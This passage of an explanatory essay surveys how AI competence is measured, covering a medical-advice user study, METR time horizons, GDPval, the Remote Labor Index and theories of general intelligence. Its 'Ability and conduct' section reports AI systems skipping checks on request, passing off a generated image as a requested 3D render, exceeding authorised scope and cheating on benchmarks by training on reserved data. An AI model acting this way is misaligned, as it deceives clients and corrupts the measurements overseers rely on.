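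The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to one of the three models or to the control group, and balanced each group to resemble the UK adult population. Participants did up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. They had to choose a course of action and name every condition they thought relevant. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

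| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right action | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

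Users often left symptoms out of what they told the models. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, roughly half or more of the users failed to name one in their final answer. The relevant conditions were hard to pick out because the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

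The fall from about 95% to under 35% may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a longer list was more likely to be correct. If each suggestion had an independent 34% chance of being relevant, a list of five would contain a relevant one 87% of the time (1 − 0.66⁵). Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may well have listed more when working alone. The course of action is a fairer comparison because each answer gave exactly one. The gap was smaller on that measure, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

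People who used a model also didn't choose a better course of action than the control group. Experts can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

When GPT-4o played simulated patients in place of the participants, the results were misleadingly good, with a relevant condition named 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' scores also showed no relationship to real users' scores across the scenarios, which counts against Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that cheap simulations could screen systems before tests with people.

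Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but couldn't say whether real users would benefit. The 2026 tests of ChatGPT Health and ChatGPT-5.5 don't settle this, because they measured only the models' answers, and no patient had to describe symptoms or decide what to do. A model that asked how quickly a headache began, as a doctor would, might prevent much of the loss that occurs when patients describe their symptoms. Giving one clear recommendation instead of several possible conditions might reduce the loss that occurs when they decide what to do. A model could improve at both of these consultation skills without learning any more medicine.

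### A test for competence

A system is competent at a task if it brings about the right result, does so across varied cases, and recovers from its errors.

Medical advice succeeds when the patient gets appropriate care. A correct diagnosis that the patient never takes in doesn't meet that standard, even if the patient is partly to blame. The standard is demanding, but people also apply it to doctors, whose job includes making themselves understood.

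Testing varied cases helps to rule out luck. The philosopher Katherine Hawley describes Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she absent-mindedly taps the cigarette packet. Susie succeeds every time without knowing how to annoy him, and would fail if she had to smoke without a packet. A tester should likewise vary an AI system's tasks, using new wording, missing or irrelevant details, and situations that the developer didn't anticipate.

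Recovering from errors matters because small errors add up. A system that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of finishing without an error (0.95¹⁰). If it notices and repairs four out of five of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and its chance of finishing without one rises to about 90%. A tester can measure recovery by planting a mistake, such as an outdated phone number, and seeing whether the system catches it. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the model began with correct advice but added wrong advice after the user supplied more details.

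Passing this test doesn't prove that a system thinks. Block's machine would pass it throughout an hour-long typed conversation, if anyone could build it. The test also needs a pass mark, which should be much higher for giving injections than for recommending films.

### Do people pass it?

People in the medical study often chose the wrong course of action. Across all four groups, only 43% of responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. All four groups also tended to underestimate how serious the condition was. Most people in the control group chose wrongly even though they could use the whole internet.

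Human performance also changes with the wording of a problem. Students solved Wason's card puzzle far more often when it was about beer. Competence can't require perfection, since normal people also misread sentences, get confused and lose interest in long conversations, as Block points out.

People do much better at tasks they have practised. An experienced driver can handle an unfamiliar town in the rain and find another route if she misses a turning. Many workplaces also expect errors and have someone else catch them, as when a pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription. A reasonable pass mark for an AI system is therefore the success rate of qualified people doing the same job with their usual checks.

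That rate is often unknown. Mancoridis and colleagues recruited economics PhD students to write examples for their game theory questions, but didn't have a separate group of students define the concepts and then answer those questions. That inexpensive experiment would show how much of the gap between stating a concept and using it is specific to AI.

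## Completing work that takes hours or days

Most paid work takes much longer than a few minutes. A bookkeeper closing a company's accounts may make hundreds of small decisions over two days, and one invoice entered in the wrong currency can make the final figure wrong. An AI system that is very good at each step can therefore still be bad at the whole job.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent and the system never repairs one, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000.

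If the system repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. It can then do a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success as it had without repairs. It finishes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time.

Real errors are more complicated than the calculation assumes. A bookkeeper who misunderstood which year she was closing would get every later step wrong, and checking that the totals agree wouldn't reveal the mistake. Repairs can also introduce new errors, and some errors do no harm. The calculation therefore shows why repair matters, but not how often a real system will succeed.

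Some evidence suggests that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read 31 failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Since o1 failed on harder tasks, these counts don't show that it was more likely to give up.

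### METR's time horizon

The steps in a job are hard to count, so Kwa and colleagues at METR measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Their 170 tasks, mostly in software, take people from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a certain type of file from four file names takes about three seconds.

They paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. (For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the time themselves.) AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted this curve:

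*p*(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, and the fit determines *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Because σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is about 1.39, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by e^(1.39/β), using natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and the ratio is five, its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. Its 99% horizon on that curve would be about 35 seconds, though METR has too few short tasks to measure such high reliability with confidence.

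If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. The actual ratio is larger, which means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer than it would if the risk were constant. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For many of the tasks it failed, more attempts therefore wouldn't have helped.

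In the two sets that contain the longer tasks, human professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time on such tasks may therefore be doing about as well as they did.

### The latest horizons, and why the highest are unreliable

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
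| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first value comes from Kwa and colleagues and the next three from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the last two. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are a little too high.

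On METR's new tasks, horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But a model's measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR uses. When METR switched to the new tasks and new testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, though none of the models had changed.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, a tester needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. METR has few tasks long enough that the best models usually fail them, so a handful of unusually easy or faulty ones could change the estimate by many hours. As of August 2026, METR's list had no time horizon for any model newer than Mythos Preview.

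A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals another problem. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on each other.

The human times also come from people who were new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between 27 minutes and an hour and a half. The AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict, so a long horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's day a system could take over.

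METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both.

### GDPval and single deliverables

The best-known test of work outside software is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries that contribute heavily to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the tasks. For each task, the AI system produces work such as a spreadsheet, a document or a set of slides, and judges compare it with a professional's version.

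GPT-4o won or tied only 13.7% of these comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. The best models at GDPval's launch came much closer to the quality of experts' work and did some tasks about 100 times faster, according to *GDPval-AA*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

Artificial Analysis now ranks models on these tasks with Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1,890. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of direct comparisons between them. The scores don't measure how often a model beats professionals, so even a gain of hundreds of points since 2025 wouldn't show how much that rate had changed.

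Newer systems also need fewer steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 24 turns per GDPval task for GPT-6 Astra in September, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. A system that takes fewer turns has fewer chances to make an error or notice one.

### The Remote Labor Index and whole projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. Its designers collected 550 finished jobs from freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240. The jobs include making an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and redrawing an engagement ring with a different stone. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per job and charged a median of $200.

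The AI system gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the freelancer delivered. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

That rate was 2.5% for the best system when the test came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 was based on the 218 projects evaluators had judged by then, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If we treat the projects as a random sample, the 95% interval around 15.8% runs from about 12% to 21%. Scale Labs' July 2026 list had no results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do considerably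 better.

Part of the rise came from the harness. The newer systems had up to 24 hours per project and over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each draft before the first one revised it. The testers also raised the computing budget per project from $30 to $50 for most of the newer models, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. These are reasonable ways to find out what a system can do, but they mean the sixfold rise doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

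Most failed projects in the early tests had basic faults. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the failures to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, and some had more than one fault. The newer work looks much better but still falls short on close inspection. For example, the prongs holding the stone in Fable 5's ring were crudely rounded.

AI doesn't judge these projects well yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its results for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. Checking a project properly requires opening each file in the right program and looking closely. This is one of the skills that the systems under test still lack, so they also can't find and fix the faults in their own work.

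### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

Within the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as the time people needed increases, so the length of the freelance projects doesn't seem to explain the lower scores. These systems can't yet transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that take people hours. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate time horizons from the projects.

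The type of work probably explains more of the gap. GDPval's outputs are mainly documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets, and language models are trained on a lot of text and numbers. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or architectural drawings, so the system must operate unfamiliar programs and judge how the result looks or sounds.

Many of the freelance projects also contain several deliverables that have to fit together. If a system has an 80% chance of getting each of five files right, and the client needs all five, its chance of success is only 33% (0.8⁵). In some of the early failures, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, which a test that scores one file at a time would miss.

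Neither test covers everything in a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that AI systems should become more useful in practice as they improve on both tests, but that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole professions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, though freelancers often spend a good part of a job finding out what the client wants.

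### Computer use and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can complete tasks by operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. In OpenAI's simulated timings, Astra took about 47% less time than Sol, which would put Sol at roughly 75 minutes per task.

A percentage like this could be the share of tasks that a system finished or the average share of points it earned. The difference matters for long tasks, because a system that correctly completes nine of the ten parts of every task would score 90% with partial credit and 0% without it. Astra's 72.6% is good evidence of progress over Sol on the same test, but it doesn't by itself show that Astra finishes nearly three-quarters of such tasks.

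### Choosing research experiments

Two studies from late 2026 compared AI systems directly with experts on long technical work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research and interpret the results. One problem was to select the best training text for a small language model from a huge pool of web pages in nine languages.

To separate this skill from programming, the researchers had the model under test describe each experiment in words. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip.

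The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with the same AI programmer. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read up on the field first, but they couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, and only the best attempt at each problem counted.

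Jaffe and Sherburn scored each model by how much less computing it needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 had 1.68, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 leaves open whether it beat the experts. (Both refused one of the eight problems, so their scores are based on seven.)

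This is strong evidence that Opus 5.5 can choose experiments better than very good researchers when the problem and the scoring are fixed. Counting only the best human attempt made the comparison harder for the model. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

But the experts were more careful about chance. The best ones measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no completely new idea in any submission from the models or the experts, which suggests that the test offers little room for major discoveries.

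The test doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, which is a large part of research. The test also provides an unusually clear measure of progress. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be chance because there were so few problems, and the experts never attempted this harder version.

### Building an AI agent for a business

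In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI systems a less clearly defined job, which was to build a working AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. A simulated client described the job broadly and gave details only when asked. The finished agent then had to handle cases its builder had never seen.

Two people attempted each of the seven jobs, with a loose four-hour limit. They could use Claude Code, a programming tool, with Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone for up to three hours.

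| Job | Two human attempts | Opus 4.8 alone, average |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

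The better of the two people beat the AI's average on every job except the slides. Averaged over both attempts and all seven jobs, people scored about 0.58 and Opus 4.8 scored about 0.54. With only two people per job, that difference is too small to mean much. The AI average also includes only builds that produced a working agent, which inflates its score. The people had Opus 4.8 to help them, so the results don't show what they could have built without it.

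People were clearly better at finding out what the client wanted. They drew out 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 65% for the best model, Claude Opus 5. An agent builder who never asks which invoices need a manager's approval can write code that works but doesn't do what the client needs. Patients in Bean and colleagues' study had a similar problem, because the chatbots they consulted often worked from an incomplete list of symptoms.

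The AI systems were also poor at testing their own work. They wrote practice tests for the agents they built, but in 65% of builds the agents scored almost perfectly on these tests and much worse on the real cases. For Opus 4.8, a round of improvements raised the score on its own tests by an average of 16.9 points per build, but the score on the real cases by only 3.2. This limits how far error repair can help on long jobs, because tests that are too easy miss the remaining errors.

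Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one in this comparison, scored 59.1% on the main measure. That measure uses the lowest score from three builds on each test case, so it rewards reliability and can't be compared with the human averages. Nobody has published a comparison of Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra with humans on these jobs.

### Research judged by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

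This test is more realistic than TasteVal in one important respect, because the agents had no automatic score to show whether they were getting closer to a good paper. But two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and reviewers also reject most papers that people submit to NeurIPS. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A larger study could give human researchers the same question and the same amount of time, then mix their papers with the agents' and have judges assess them without knowing which were which.

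### Ability and conduct

An AI system that can complete a long job may still go beyond its instructions or take shortcuts that the client would never have accepted. These are failures of conduct rather than ability, like those of a builder who finishes a kitchen quickly and well but knocks down a wall that the owner had told him to leave alone.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this by having the simulated client push for bad practice. In the 24 cases they could score, the systems mostly resisted when the client openly objected to a safeguard, but they complied every time the client asked them to skip checks on the finished agent. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. The model was crude and misshapen, and GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator instead. A client who looked only at the picture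 would have missed both the poor model and the misconduct of substituting a generated image.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

AI systems can also distort measurements of their ability by breaking the rules to raise their scores. METR therefore has people review suspicious attempts before it calculates a time horizon. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every attempt and confirmed its findings by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. Jaffe and Sherburn found no violations in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. However, they had written the instructions and designed the problems to discourage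 cheating, so these systems might still break rules in an ordinary workplace.

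## One scale of intelligence or a profile of abilities

GPT-6 Astra has solved almost all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index fails more than four in five freelance projects. One way to judge who is smarter from such results is to look for a single scale that can place every system and every person. The alternative is a cognitive profile, which has a separate score for each ability.

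### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most ambitious single scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be a program or a person pressing buttons. The agent takes actions, and the environment, μ, returns observations and rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, but a good agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. The reward defines the goal, so an environment can represent almost any game, puzzle or job. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

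V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros are simple because a short program can print them, while a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no short description. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

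Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple one and nothing in the complex one scores 0.9/8, or about 0.113. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores 0.5/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.063, of which the complex environment contributes only about 0.001.

This is why Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does badly on this scale. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence, because if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

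They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best one. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A practical objection is that the situations people care about, such as a hospital ward at night, get almost no weight because they have no short description. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

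### Why nobody can calculate the score

K, the length of the shortest program that does a job, cannot be computed in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of these may run forever without producing an answer, and no general method can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011) still tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but any such test also needs a reference machine.

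The reference machine is, roughly, the programming language used to measure program length. A program written for one machine will run on another with a translator added, so switching machines can lengthen the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

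Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the weighting of environments can distort an intelligence score. They construct a weighting that gives 99.9% of the total weight to an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward for ever and another leads to no reward for ever. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. The weights depend on the choice of a reference machine, and with a suitable machine even an agent that does nothing can come close to the top score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible intelligence on one machine, can come close to the bottom on another.

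Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, which is a fair defence of the original measure, but they report that nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The formula gives a single scale only after someone has chosen a machine, and that choice determines how much each environment counts.

### The general factor in people

Psychologists came to a single scale from the opposite direction, by looking at test results. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so somebody with a large vocabulary is also likely to be better than average at puzzles with shapes. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, accounts for this pattern. In its simplest form, the theory is

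score on a test = λ × *g* + *s*

where λ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *s* is everything specific to that test, including luck. If all the scores have the same spread, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. (A correlation of 1 means that one score perfectly predicts the other, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.) Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have a correlation of 0.56.

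The general factor, *g*, describes differences within a group. If everybody had the same scores, there would be no correlations and no *g*, however clever they all were. The correlations also don't show what causes them. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan argues that intelligence tests reflect a culture's current values and conditions. Teenagers now pass calculus classes, which almost nobody could have done a few centuries ago, but he doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than adults were then. His argument counts against treating *g* as a fixed quantity in a person's head, though it doesn't refute the correlations.

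### A common factor among AI models

Models show the same pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early studies. A 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and others covered 29 models and found three related factors and an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 and fitted a single factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in scores.

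Later figures are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Having so few benchmarks raises the figure, since one factor would explain at least 20% of the variation even if the five tests were unrelated. The same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult knowledge, though some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models.

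A common factor is easy to explain when the models differ so much in size and age. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and arithmetic skill would correlate because all three increase with age. Similarly, models built with more computing tend to be better at most things. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found models' abilities to be highly correlated with the computing used in their main phase of training. Bojie Li's results suggest that abilities can improve separately when size stays the same, since newer small models reasoned much better than older ones but recalled no more obscure facts.

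### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses this regularity to give each model one number. A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because developers test new models on hard benchmarks and often never ran the old models on them. The index therefore estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using the S-shaped curve σ that METR uses for time horizons:

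expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one two units above it should score 88%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they did take. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never met.

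Combining benchmark results into a single index is a sensible way to track progress, but the units are arbitrary, so a model with twice the score isn't twice as capable. A single number also can't show that a model is excellent at maths but unable to remember its user, and if none of the benchmarks test such memory, the index can't reflect it at all.

Epoch AI's index rates AI models. A researcher could give people the same benchmarks and use the index's formula to calculate their scores, but those scores would be comparable to the models' scores only if the benchmarks measured the same thing in people and models.

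### When one test measures two different things

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if equally able members of both groups get the same score on average. An arithmetic test with long questions in English lacks it if one group is still learning English. That group would score lower on average than fluent speakers who are equally good at arithmetic, because the test also measures reading in English.

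Comparing people with models on a single scale is harder than comparing people with each other. Psychologists measure working memory by asking people to repeat a list of digits backwards, which is hard because they have to hold the list in mind. A language model has the whole list in its context and can refer to it while writing each digit. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for working memory with text and none for working memory with sounds, so a test that used only text would badly overestimate its working memory for sounds.

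Even if test scores show a general factor among people and another among AI models, the two groups may not share a single scale. Suppose three people score 10, 20 and 30 in maths, and each gets the same score in memory. Three models score 30, 40 and 50 in maths, and 10, 20 and 30 in memory. Within each group the two tests correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the differences in scores. But the weakest model matches the best person in maths and the worst person in memory, so no single number can rank it correctly against the people on both tests.

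*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims, as a theorem, that a general factor among language models has nothing in common with human *g*. Its formula only lists possible causes of the models' factor, such as correlations in the training data, which is too little to support the claim. The claim is also unnecessary, because anyone who wants to use one scale for people and models has the burden of showing that the tests work the same way in both groups. One way to check is to compare people and models with the same total score and see whether the same questions are hard for both.

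AI systems and people can still be compared on a specific task. If a system fills in 95% of tax returns correctly and accountants manage 90%, the system is better at tax returns. Using a test score to predict performance on other tasks is less reliable, because a machine with a given score can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do. Melanie Mitchell makes this point about the bar exam and similar tests in the Scientific American article.

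### GPT-5's ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence that has general intelligence (*g*) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Each of the ten broad abilities on their list counts for ten points of an AI's score.

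| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
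| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently and without hallucinating | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, writing, sums and reactions | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The subscores matter as much as the totals. GPT-5 lost three points for reasoning, two for induction and one for working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. It got full marks for speed in reading, writing and arithmetic but none for tasks such as reacting to a sound or moving a mouse pointer, so its low speed score doesn't mean that it thinks slowly. Both models got zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, so any improvement between them was too small to earn a point.

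A total of 100% would also be harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it describes somebody highly proficient in all ten areas. Many graduates would fall short of that because they would lose points for calculus or rhythm.

### How to average a zero

GPT-5's total is an arithmetic mean. Its ten scores add up to 57 out of 100, so the average is 5.7 out of ten, or 57%. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

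(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its geometric mean zero, whatever its other scores are. If it had earned a single point there, the product of the ten scores would be 7,257,600 and the tenth root about 4.9, or 49%. The arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57% to 58%.

The choice between a single scale and a profile depends on whether one ability can make up for another. A deaf person can follow a film with subtitles, so reading can make up for some of what hearing would provide. But being good at calculus doesn't help an assistant remember what a client said last week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would still be severely limited. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

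Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean:

*M*(*p*) = (average of the scores, each raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* = 1, *M*(*p*) is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score in the profile as *p* becomes very negative. Setting *p* = 0.5 means averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result, which gives GPT-5 about 50%. Fourati's coherence score is the average of *M*(*p*) over all *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

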